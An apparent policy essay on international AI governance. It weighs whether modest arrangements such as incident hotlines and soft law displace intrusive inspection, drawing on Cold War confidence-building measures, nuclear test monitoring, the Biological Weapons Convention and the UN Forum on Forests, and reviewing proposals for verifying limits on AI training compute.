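Another obstacle is the staff and budget that grow up around an existing task. Officials of a joint body may protect the role they have, although Haas expected them to press for a larger one. An office that depends on voluntary incident reports could lose the goodwill of the companies and governments that send them if it asked for the power to search their computers. It would also have hired people good at analysing reports, while inspection needs people who can examine chips and records on site.

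A poor arrangement can survive even if most of its members would prefer a better one. *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) explains that recasting an institution requires a large political and analytical investment, which governments make only if they expect others to do so too. Until they share that expectation, the institution continues despite growing reasons to change it. For AI, a serious accident could lead every government to expect the others to act.

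An existing body also gives opponents of inspection an easier argument. Without one, lobbyists who want to keep inspectors out may have to claim that AI poses no serious international danger. Once the body exists, they can accept the danger and claim that governments are already dealing with it. This will sound more convincing if the body has a grand name and a broad mandate than if it is a narrow hotline that openly has no power to check anything, so the founders can reduce the risk by describing the body modestly.

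A government that cites an existing panel when it refuses inspection might have refused anyway for military reasons. Evidence for substitution therefore has to come from cases in which the panel's existence changed the government's decision.

### Soft law in the hands of opponents

Abbott and Snidal described how voluntary rules can prepare states for binding ones. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, accepted that this happens but objected that the account was incomplete, because states and other groups that dislike an existing rule may promote a new one to weaken it. Often the existing rule is binding and the new one is a softer text that opponents can adopt more easily. Two conflicting texts then apply to the same activity, and each government can cite the one it prefers.

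Shaffer and Pollack expected the outcome to depend on relations between powerful states. Soft and hard law usually build on each other when those states agree on a common approach. When the states disagree, especially over a rule that would benefit one at the expense of another, they tend to promote rival rules in whichever forum favours them. The main example was the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) then found that soft law had undermined long-standing norms in the debate over military intervention for humanitarian purposes and made the law less clear.

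The United States and China disagree about a great deal in AI, so their relations look more like the unfavourable case. However, there is no binding treaty on AI inspection for a non-binding text to weaken, so the argument has to be stretched from weakening an existing rule to preventing a future one. For example, a state might promote a UN declaration that only national authorities should examine AI laboratories, and later cite it against a proposal for international inspectors. Such a declaration would harm inspection in a way that a simple exchange of incident reports would not.

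Shaffer and Pollack also warned that conflict can weaken the useful features of soft law. Governments share information freely in an informal forum partly because doing so has few consequences. If they expect somebody to use the results elsewhere, they start to bargain over the wording. For example, if Washington cited an incident report from Beijing to justify new restrictions on chip exports, Beijing would probably report less the next time. The channel would still exist, but it would provide neither good warnings nor the practice in cooperation that gradual growth depends on.

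### Starting deep with few members

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom examined the standards a multilateral body sets for admission and the order and speed in which it admits new members. They argued that a body can achieve deeper cooperation by starting with a few states that want it and admitting others later. Such a body takes on a demanding task from the start and then expands its membership, whereas the usual gradual approach is to start with many states and a light task, in the hope of making the task more demanding later.

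The order in which states join could matter. Suppose five states would let inspectors into 90, 70, 40, 20 and 10 percent of their large data centres. If all five negotiate together and each has a veto, the agreement covers 10 percent. If the two most willing states negotiate alone, they can agree on 70 percent and then offer the others membership on the same terms. Some may join once they have seen that inspectors keep secrets, or once staying outside means losing access to advanced chips.

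The voting rule now has the opposite effect. If any change needs everyone's consent, a hesitant newcomer cannot lower the standard, because the founders can block the change. Consensus tends to preserve existing terms, whether strict or weak.

A drawback of this approach is that it covers fewer states. In 1996 the three authors noted that deeply cooperative bodies often have few members and that large ones tend to cooperate only in shallow ways. They asked whether states must sometimes choose between solving a problem and building a community, and answered that nobody knew. The choice is particularly awkward for AI. A strict agreement among Britain, Canada and Japan might work well and still leave out most of the leading laboratories. A founding group that has to include both the United States and China would be small, but it would have to start with the two members that are hardest to bring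 together.

A demanding treaty also does not guarantee compliance. Downs and colleagues report that arms control scholars regard the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as both the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the most violated. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. Starting with a demanding agreement therefore requires both inspectors and a willingness to act on what they find.

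### AI proposals that begin with intrusive powers

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes what it calls whole-lab inspection, in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to laboratories and data centres, and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could question employees and use AI systems to search the logs for suspicious activity.

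The proposal relies on records that companies already keep. Many companies log employees' screens and keystrokes and save the details of every large computing job. To look for hidden projects elsewhere, the two governments would obtain production and sales records from chip makers and compare them with the computing power each company had declared. They would also check satellite images and electricity use. In theory, inspectors could then enforce limits on AI systems that design better AI systems, without waiting for new technology that protects secrets.

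The article argues that the agreement would need no goodwill, because each country has its own reasons to prevent reckless development by the other. It also argues that inspection would expose little that spies could not steal anyway. This second claim is the least convincing part of the case, because theft is uncertain and usually incomplete, while an inspector would have permanent access to almost everything. A government can also lose secrets to spies without having to defend the loss to its legislature.

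The AI Frontiers article concludes that political will is missing. It says this could emerge quickly if advanced AI caused serious instability, and cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads. According to Baker, however, those inspections followed earlier arms limits that the two countries had verified mainly by satellite. The article argues that governments do not need long technical preparation before they begin, but it does not claim that hotlines or scientific reports would make inspection less likely.

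In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. Their treaty would stop progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would operate under an executive council initially made up of the United States and China.

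The draft sets limits by the number of basic calculations that a training run uses:

- Below 10²² calculations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training is prohibited.

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computing used to develop DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They could demand inspections of suspicious sites, interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The treaty would also ban some research, since better methods can produce a more dangerous model from the same amount of computing.

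Scher and colleagues do not claim that modest agreements replace stronger ones either. They acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and they include a staged plan for reaching it from present conditions. They also give a separate reason to hurry, which is that advanced chips may spread to more places and their supply chain may become less concentrated, making monitoring harder. A modest agreement that occupied negotiators for five years could then do harm even if it left every government as willing to accept inspection as before.

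A third proposal, from March 2025, is closer to existing institutions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty that would set a computing threshold above which developers face compulsory audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would be conditional, allowing work above the threshold to continue if it passed the audits.

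The paper reviews work by many researchers who consider existing voluntary efforts insufficient. But such efforts can be insufficient without being an obstacle to a treaty, and the proposal depends on institutes that mostly began with voluntary testing. It also needs better tests than were available when the paper was written. Britain's institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Joint work on testing would therefore be useful preparation for the treaty.

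None of the three proposals provides evidence that modest arrangements prevent strict ones. They show that some specialists think inspection is possible without a long period of reporting first. A supporter of the substitution view can use the proposals to describe what governments might be giving up, but still has to show that a hotline would lead governments to give it up.

### When the alternative is no agreement

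The main objection to the substitution view is that a weak arrangement often doesn't displace a stronger one. If neither Washington nor Beijing would accept inspectors this year, refusing a hotline does not make inspections more likely. Supporters of strict rules may be comparing a disappointing agreement with an ideal one that no government has offered to sign.

The best reply is that the comparison should include later years. A hotline that displaces nothing when governments create it may still displace inspection after an accident, when the public demands action and inspection briefly becomes possible. Leaders could then double the existing body's budget and announce that they had responded, whereas without that body they would have to create something new or visibly do nothing.

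Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a serious enough accident in the next fifteen years, and that governments will accept inspection only after one. Without a hotline, they would accept it in 30 percent of such cases, so the overall chance of inspection is 12 percent. If the hotline lets them settle for a smaller response, the 30 percent might fall to 20 and the overall chance to 8 percent. If its staff and shared definitions instead make inspection easier to negotiate, the 30 percent might rise to 40 and the overall chance to 16 percent. Both sides can therefore agree that a hotline changes nothing before an accident and still disagree about its value.

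This reply makes the substitution view plausible, but it gives governments little reason to refuse the hotline. Under the pessimistic assumption, refusing raises the chance of inspection by four percentage points, but the government goes without warnings for up to fifteen years, including any that might have prevented the accident. Refusal makes more sense if the modest body would be expensive, if its founders intend it to block stronger rules, or if governments are already close to accepting inspection and would use the smaller agreement to avoid it.

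## Whether sharing information creates the trust that inspection needs

Supporters of gradual growth expect regular exchanges to build trust, and trust to make inspection acceptable later. Trust can mean at least three things here. Trust in intentions is the belief that a rival wants to keep its promises. Trust in competence is the belief that the rival knows how to keep them. For example, a report of "no serious incidents" is only reassuring if the people who wrote it would recognise one. Trust in a procedure is the belief that it will not leak secrets, whoever carries it out.

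A government can trust another in one respect without trusting it in others. American officials might believe that the Chinese government sincerely wants to prevent accidents but doubt that its regulators know what small laboratories are doing. They might also believe that Chinese inspectors are honest and skilled but still refuse to admit them because they would see how an American company trains its models.

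### What sharing reveals about intentions

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is sincere, meaning that it would keep a safety agreement even when it could gain by cheating. Beijing then shares a safety report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives Washington's new estimate:

P(sincere | act) = P(act | sincere) × P(sincere) / [P(act | sincere) × P(sincere) + P(act | insincere) × P(insincere)]

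The estimate moves a lot only if an insincere government would seldom do the same thing. Say that sincere governments share such a report 95 percent of the time and insincere ones 85 percent of the time. The new estimate is then

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

Accepting inspection is much better evidence of sincerity than sharing information, because a government that plans to cheat has more to hide. If sincere governments accept inspection 90 percent of the time and insincere ones 20 percent, acceptance raises the estimated probability that a government is sincere from 50 to about 82 percent.

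| Act | Sincere governments do it | Insincere governments do it | Estimate if Beijing does it | Estimate if Beijing refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share a report | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Accept inspection | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

The percentages are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any act that is easy for everyone, sincere or not. Sharing a report is weak evidence of sincerity, while refusing to share one is fairly strong evidence against it. A reporting scheme that breaks down can therefore reduce trust in intentions by more than it raised that trust while it worked.

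Later reports add little to what Washington learns from the first, because a government that shares one harmless report to look cooperative will probably share the next for the same reason. Even if each report were independent evidence, Washington would need fourteen of them to learn as much as it would from one acceptance of inspection.

Some critics of talks with China expect Beijing to use engagement as a performance and as a chance to complain about export controls, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* If they are right, Beijing would attend the meetings whether or not it was sincere, and Washington could learn almost nothing about its sincerity from its attendance.

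A report can be much better evidence of sincerity if it contains something the government would rather hide. Suppose Beijing reports a serious accident that no foreign government had noticed. If sincere governments would do this 60 percent of the time and insincere ones 15 percent, the estimated chance that Beijing is sincere rises from 50 to 80 percent, nearly as much as it does with inspection. An incident channel can therefore build trust in intentions, but mainly when a government uses it to report something embarrassing, which is rare.

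### Concessions that cost something

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, developed a well-known model of how states can reassure one another. In the model, a state that wants cooperation makes a concession risky enough that a state planning to exploit the other side would not make it. This works if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Kydd discussed the model in connection with the series of concessions that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, made to the West in the late 1980s.

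A simplified version shows how large such a concession should be. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will respond well. Lasting cooperation would be worth 100 units to a sincere government but only 40 to an insincere one, which would rather have an advantage. Each will make a concession if the loss is smaller than its expected gain, which is 50 units for the sincere government and 20 for the insincere one.

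- If the concession costs 10 units, both make it, and it reveals nothing.
- If it costs 30, only the sincere government makes it.
- If it costs 60, neither does.

With a 20 percent chance of a good response, the expected gains fall to 20 and 8 units, and only a concession that gives up between 8 and 20 units distinguishes the two. Greater suspicion therefore calls for a smaller first step, but one that still involves some sacrifice. This supports a version of gradual growth in which every step requires a sacrifice. For AI, a government might open one data centre to a short foreign visit before it considers opening the rest.

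The opposing view in international relations is that states must assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Their result makes it more plausible that costly signals change beliefs, but the participants, unlike states, had no military secrets to lose.

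A government can also send a costly signal by passing a law that forces its own laboratories to slow down or accept audits. Such a law is a burden whatever the rival does, and it does not expose the country to foreign spies. The rival still has to judge whether the government wanted the law for other reasons, such as controlling powerful companies.

### Military exercises in Europe, 1975 to 1986

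During the Cold War, a large military exercise could look like preparation for an attack. In August 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included confidence-building measures. These are steps such as giving notice of exercises, exchanging data or inviting observers, and they are meant to reduce suspicion without limiting what armed forces can do. In 1986, the same states agreed on much stronger terms at a conference in Stockholm.

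| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large land exercises | 21 days, for more than 25,000 troops | 42 days, for 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal, up to three times a year in each country |

The overall move from voluntary information to compulsory access looks like what gradual growth predicts, but the years in between fit less well. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near Poland, Zapad-81, without giving the number of troops. Relations worsened over the following years, and *Giving Real Life to Helsinki Accords*, a draft written eleven years after the Final Act, found considerably less security and cooperation in Europe than in 1975.

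The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, and delegates spent the first eighteen months arguing about its purpose. The Soviet Union and its allies mainly wanted declarations, while the NATO countries wanted concrete measures. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and met President Reagan in Geneva that November. The delegates formed working groups at the end of 1985, but a substantial agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept on-site inspection, and they finished in September.

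Before the Stockholm accord, the Soviet Union had never given a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. *Accord at Stockholm* calls the accord the first arms control agreement since SALT II in 1979. American inspectors used the new right in August 1987, when they visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

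The timing suggests that Gorbachev's change of policy mattered more than the earlier notices. The Soviet Union had exchanged notices for a decade without accepting inspectors, then accepted them within eighteen months of Gorbachev taking office. In December 1987 it also agreed to inspections of its intermediate-range missile sites, although no system of advance notices had covered those missiles.

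But the Helsinki process did make the agreement easier to reach. It had produced a regular series of meetings, and the one in Madrid from 1980 to 1983 gave the Stockholm conference its mandate, which required any new measures to be verifiable. Governments already knew how to notify each other of military exercises and observe them, so the delegates could strengthen existing practices when Moscow changed its mind. Without that preparation, Gorbachev might still have accepted inspectors, but probably later or in another forum.

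The Stockholm inspections also let host countries keep many secrets. A team of up to four people had 48 hours to survey an area from the ground or the air, and the host could keep the team out of restricted areas, military installations and vehicles. This limited access was enough because an inspector can see an army gathering without looking inside its tanks. The whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers proposed would require far more trust in the procedure, because the evidence would be in the code and the computing records.

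### Monitoring nuclear tests, 1976 to 1996

Governments were arguing about inspections of nuclear tests well before Helsinki. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on testing, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they might also spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

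Better science could still narrow the uncertainty. In 1976 a UN-backed disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its seismologists, who came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries, designed a worldwide system for detecting explosions. They exchanged mainly summary measurements of seismic signals in their first large trial, in 1984, and full recordings in the second, in 1991. A third trial began in 1995.

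This work could build trust in the network's capabilities. A Soviet seismologist who had helped to test the network would know how small an explosion it could detect, without having to take an American colleague's word for it. The work did much less to make governments want a test ban. The Reagan administration declined to resume negotiations on one in 1982, so Soviet secrecy was not the only obstacle.

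The Soviet Union allowed access to the test sites themselves under Gorbachev. In 1986, during his moratorium on Soviet tests, a private American group placed seismometers near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Scientists outside government gained access before officials did, but they needed the Soviet government's permission.

The Joint Verification Experiment followed in 1988. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified the treaty and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. American officials wanted to bury a cable near each bomb and measure the explosion as the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements. The experiment tested both methods on one explosion in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in September,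 with each country's scientists working at the other's site.

In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that let each take on-site measurements of any test by the other with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty, signed in 1974, entered into force that December.

The experiment is probably the best historical support for joint technical work between rivals. It gave each side practical knowledge of the other's method and let both find out what foreign scientists would learn at a test site. However, it was a rehearsal for inspection and much more intrusive than an exchange of reports. Moscow had accepted inspectors at its missile sites a few months earlier, so the experiment cannot explain why Moscow became willing to admit foreigners. It helps explain how the two governments settled a technical dispute once both wanted a settlement.

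Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They used ideas that the Group of Scientific Experts had developed and tested over two decades. Daley takes this as evidence that shared technical work can precede political agreement. Exchanging seismic data helped create a working monitoring network, but it did not produce the political decision still needed before the treaty's on-site inspections can begin.

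Daley thinks an AI counterpart could not take decades. He suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones. Scientists, companies and government agencies would find out what a monitoring system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

### Verification without trust in intentions

Many supporters of verification think governments inspect each other because they lack trust, not because they have already built it. A government certain of its rival's good faith would have no need to check. *If you can't trust then verify* supports this view with the example of Washington and Moscow, which verified nuclear agreements for decades. On this view, the designers of an AI agreement should plan every part of the system on the assumption that the parties distrust each other.

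Distrust already shapes the AI debate. JD Vance, the US vice president, said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes him and proposes a device for checking AI computing clusters. The device would tap the network cables and record traffic for later examination, without requiring either country to trust the processors inside the cluster.

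Chinese researchers have made similar arguments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls for AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography can also prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model or its data. A government could then accept the evidence without judging whether the other government is sincere.

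An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains the basic technique. One country runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, with proof that it used the right program and the right data. For example, the result could be a yes or no on whether a training run stayed below a limit.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, notes that some recent Nvidia chips already support confidential computing, which protects data while a machine processes it. This allows limited checks on less sensitive work, but checks on highly sensitive work would require serious investment in data centre security. Sending human inspectors would not solve the problem, because without special tools they can learn almost nothing about a computer's calculations, even when standing beside it.

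Some officials think verification tools are not good enough. In the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of AI agreements with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right about verification, distrust is a good reason to refuse an agreement, but it would become a reason to use the tools if they improved.

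The counterargument is strong where it concerns trust in intentions, and the Soviet case supports it. Reagan did not need to be sure that Gorbachev was sincere before sending inspectors, and their access helped show whether he was. Shared reports therefore do not have to convince Washington that Beijing is trustworthy before inspections can begin.

Verification still needs trust in competence and in the procedure. A yes-or-no answer is useless if the government receiving it suspects that somebody has rigged the device, and the government being checked has to believe that the device sends nothing beyond that answer. The two governments can distrust each other so much that neither will accept equipment the other has touched.

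Daley adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first will not want to warn its rivals, however well the equipment works. He also describes how better analysis can make access more dangerous. A series of harmless-looking records might reveal how often a laboratory trains models or how reliable a country's computers are, especially when combined with satellite images and data on electricity use. A government that fears this will restrict its records, and its rival will then be less sure of compliance and ask for more access.

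Information sharing could reduce trust in the procedure. A government might send reports for five years and then discover that a rival's new AI system can infer military plans from the reports taken together. Daley proposes letting the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, though he thinks no one has shown that this can work against a determined state.

### Research that rivals could do together

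*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of joint research would be least dangerous for rivals. It assesses four areas of work against four risks: that the research makes AI more capable everywhere, helps a rival catch up, exposes sensitive information, or gives a partner an opportunity to do harm.

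Research on verification methods and the writing of shared protocols were found to be easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluations are used to find out things such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the answer may be sensitive. Verification mostly confirms an existing claim, such as how much computing a training run used, and better ways to confirm it are unlikely to make any model more powerful.

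Protocols are relatively safe because they mainly record what all the participants already know. A protocol might set a common definition of an AI incident, for example, to help governments compare their national reports. Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety research can also run other projects, and a partner could hide a backdoor in them.

Joint research on verification is also risky. A partner could build in a weakness that later lets it pretend to comply, and people who work in a foreign data centre might learn about its security systems. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also draw on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. This limit protects secrets because it is built into the cameras, and everyone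 can check it before the flight.

Joint research on verification tools is a better route from modest to intrusive functions than the exchange of routine reports. Researchers can study a tool together without either country admitting inspectors. If both countries help to design it, each has more reason to believe that it works and does not spy. Bucknall and colleagues expect such cooperation to increase mutual trust in the result and make governments more likely to use it. But they mainly assessed the risks of cooperating in each area, and did not measure how much trust joint work creates.

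In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers explored the possibilities and limits of verification between the US and China, drawing on lessons from past cooperation (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They present verification as a way for each country to gain confidence that the other is keeping a shared commitment, so in their account verification produces trust. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discuss how to turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims.

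They want verification tools to be developed in a "mutually trusted" way, but say the tools vary in maturity and that practical, acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, a researcher at the Mila institute in Quebec, worked on both this paper and the 2025 study, so the two do not provide fully independent support for joint research.

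Researchers already have some of the contacts they would need. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that joint research on AI governance continued and even intensified while the two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. This shows that technical contacts can survive bad relations, but also that they can continue for years without much effect on official policy.

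Governments would eventually have to test the tools on real equipment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme in which countries would install specialised verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse private records without exposing them. An early trial could use ordinary chips and training runs designed for the purpose, as the 1988 experiment used two agreed explosions. Each government could try to cheat the system and extract secrets through it before deciding whether to allow its use on a frontier model.

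## Whether a modest arrangement removes the demand for a stronger one

Governments will use verification tools only if somebody keeps asking for inspection, however good the tools become. Supporters of the two views disagree about whether a modest arrangement weakens or strengthens that demand. Four older arrangements offer some evidence. Those on biological weapons and forests stayed weak, while those on aviation safety and the ozone layer grew stronger.

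### What would show substitution

An arrangement that merely stays weak does not show substitution, because governments might have refused anything stronger anyway.

Better evidence would be a record of negotiators citing the existing arrangement as a reason to refuse a stronger one. For example, a minister might reject AI inspectors by arguing that an incident channel already deals with accidents. Evidence that governments had created the arrangement to end a campaign for something stronger would also help.

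A minister who says an existing channel makes inspectors unnecessary may be using it as a polite excuse. The statement is stronger evidence that the channel reduced demand for inspections if the government had been close to accepting them, or if campaigners gave up afterwards. Governments seldom admit to creating a body to avoid doing more, so researchers have to look at who proposed it, which powers the founders left out, and what supporters of a stronger agreement received in return.

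Evidence against substitution would be that campaigners kept pressing after the modest arrangement began, especially if they used its findings to argue for more.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and to consult one another about problems, according to a United Nations summary (2025). SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, counts 190 members after two countries joined in 2025.

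In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual returns as a confidence-building measure. The returns cover research laboratories and disease outbreaks, among other things, and since 1991 they have also covered biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. The aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", a phrase quoted in CBW Events (2025), which reports on the Convention's meetings.

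For the first three decades, fewer than half of the members sent a return in a typical year. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also describe a lack of analysis, restricted access to many of the returns, and doubts about whether they were complete and accurate. The submission rate has been rising for about a decade. CBW Events suggests that some governments may still not submit returns because it is unclear what the returns achieve.

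The returns did not expose the largest known violation. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991, with more than 50,000 employees. The programme continued for about five years after the agreement on returns. Western intelligence agencies learned its size from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989.

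The returns did not remove the demand for verification, which grew after 1986. In 1991 the members appointed experts to study ways of checking compliance, and in 1995 a body called the Ad Hoc Group began to negotiate a binding protocol. The end of the Cold War probably did more than the returns to cause this growth.

By the summer of 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page text full of disputed wording into a 218-page compromise. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, nearly all of the participants, some fifty countries, apparently wanted to conclude the negotiations. Some diplomats suspected that others had endorsed the text to win easy credit because they expected the United States to reject it.

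The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 25 July. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a double rejection because Washington refused both the draft and any further negotiation of such an agreement. Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed that summer.

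The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the decision in a speech published as Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He argued mainly that inspection would not work. The ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, which inspectors can visit regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

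Mahley also worried that inspectors might learn about American biodefence work, or infer the size of a company's market from the capacity of its plant. He did not expect the Senate to approve the text. Other American experts disagreed with him. At a congressional hearing two weeks earlier, covered in Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), a former ambassador, Leonard, had argued that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws.

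None of these objections was that the annual returns were good enough. The returns predated the protocol negotiations by nine years, so governments cannot have created them to end those negotiations. The protocol might have failed even without the American decision, because some delegations made demands that others were unlikely to accept. According to Mahley, one wanted the text to drop its references to business secrets, and there was also a demand that members dissolve their separate export controls.

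The closest thing to a substitute for the proposed protocol came after the United States rejected it. Kellerhals (2001) reported in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* that the United States promised to pursue other ways of enforcing the Convention that would not endanger its biodefence work or commercial secrets. In late 2002 the members settled for annual meetings on narrow topics, such as national laws and laboratory security. The meetings let governments show that they were still working on the Convention without reopening verification. That may have made the American refusal easier to accept, but the meetings cannot explain the refusal, because it came first.

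The demand for verification has outlasted these meetings too. In 2022 the members set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026 there was a clear consensus that the conference due in 2027 should create a further group on verification. The United States wanted this group to concentrate on the bans on acquiring and keeping weapons, while many others wanted a wider scope. Members also disagreed over whether to mention "possible legally-binding measures".

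In August 2026 delegates had formally agreed 90.6 percent of the working group's draft report, according to a count in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This was less progress than it sounds, because the group works by consensus and members who cannot agree on the whole report are free to abandon the parts they have already accepted. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the August session ended with only a brief procedural report.

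The group has five negotiating days left and plans to use them in December, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). If governments don't act at the 2027 conference, they may have to wait until the next one in 2032.

There is therefore little sign that the returns kept the Convention weak by removing the demand for something stronger. A powerful government's refusal in 2001 and the consensus rule explain more of its weakness. Decades of returns and meetings may still have moved the pressure from public view into conference rooms in Geneva, where governments could resist it more easily, but the negotiating record is not enough to determine whether they did.

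### The UN Forum on Forests

Forest policy provides better evidence that a modest arrangement can take the place of a stronger one. Before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the United States and several European countries pushed for a binding treaty on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that it would give rich countries a say over other countries' natural resources. The summit produced only a statement of principles, with "non-legally binding" in its title.

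Two temporary UN bodies continued the discussion from 1995 to 2000. By then some countries had changed sides. Canada and the European Union were leading supporters of a treaty, while the United States and Brazil opposed it. Many environmental groups had also stopped supporting one, because they feared a weak treaty would protect the timber trade more than the forests.

In 2000 the UN's Economic and Social Council created the United Nations Forum on Forests, which was open to every UN member and had no power to make binding rules. In the founding resolution, the council told the forum to consider, within five years, what mandate it might recommend for a legal framework on forests.

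Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, described the Forum as a "hollow entity" that governments had deliberately deprived of decision-making powers. He asked why they had created it instead of abandoning talks that had repeatedly failed. Part of his answer was a norm of environmental multilateralism, an expectation that governments will deal with environmental problems together. Because of this norm, even a government that did not want a forest treaty could find it awkward to drop the subject.

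This fits Dimitrov's later view that the Forum served as a decoy. The Forum followed a long campaign for a treaty, and its founders withheld the powers to adopt one. The five-year clause probably helped too, because it let supporters accept the Forum without admitting defeat and gave opponents five years in which nobody would expect a treaty.

The evidence that the Forum reduced the chance of a treaty is weaker. The talks had been deadlocked for years, and part of the public campaign had faded before the Forum existed. Dimitrov's explanation also allows that some governments may have joined out of a sense of obligation, with no plan to block anything. The Forum's rules did not prevent Canada and the European Union from negotiating a treaty with whoever was willing. They may have held back because a forest treaty without Brazil would have achieved little, whether or not the Forum existed.

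The wait did not lead to a treaty. At the Forum's fifth session, in 2005, members could not even agree on a declaration, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*. In 2007 they adopted a voluntary text, which is still not legally binding. In 2015 the Forum recommended renaming this text the UN Forest Instrument and extending the whole arrangement to 2030, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026).

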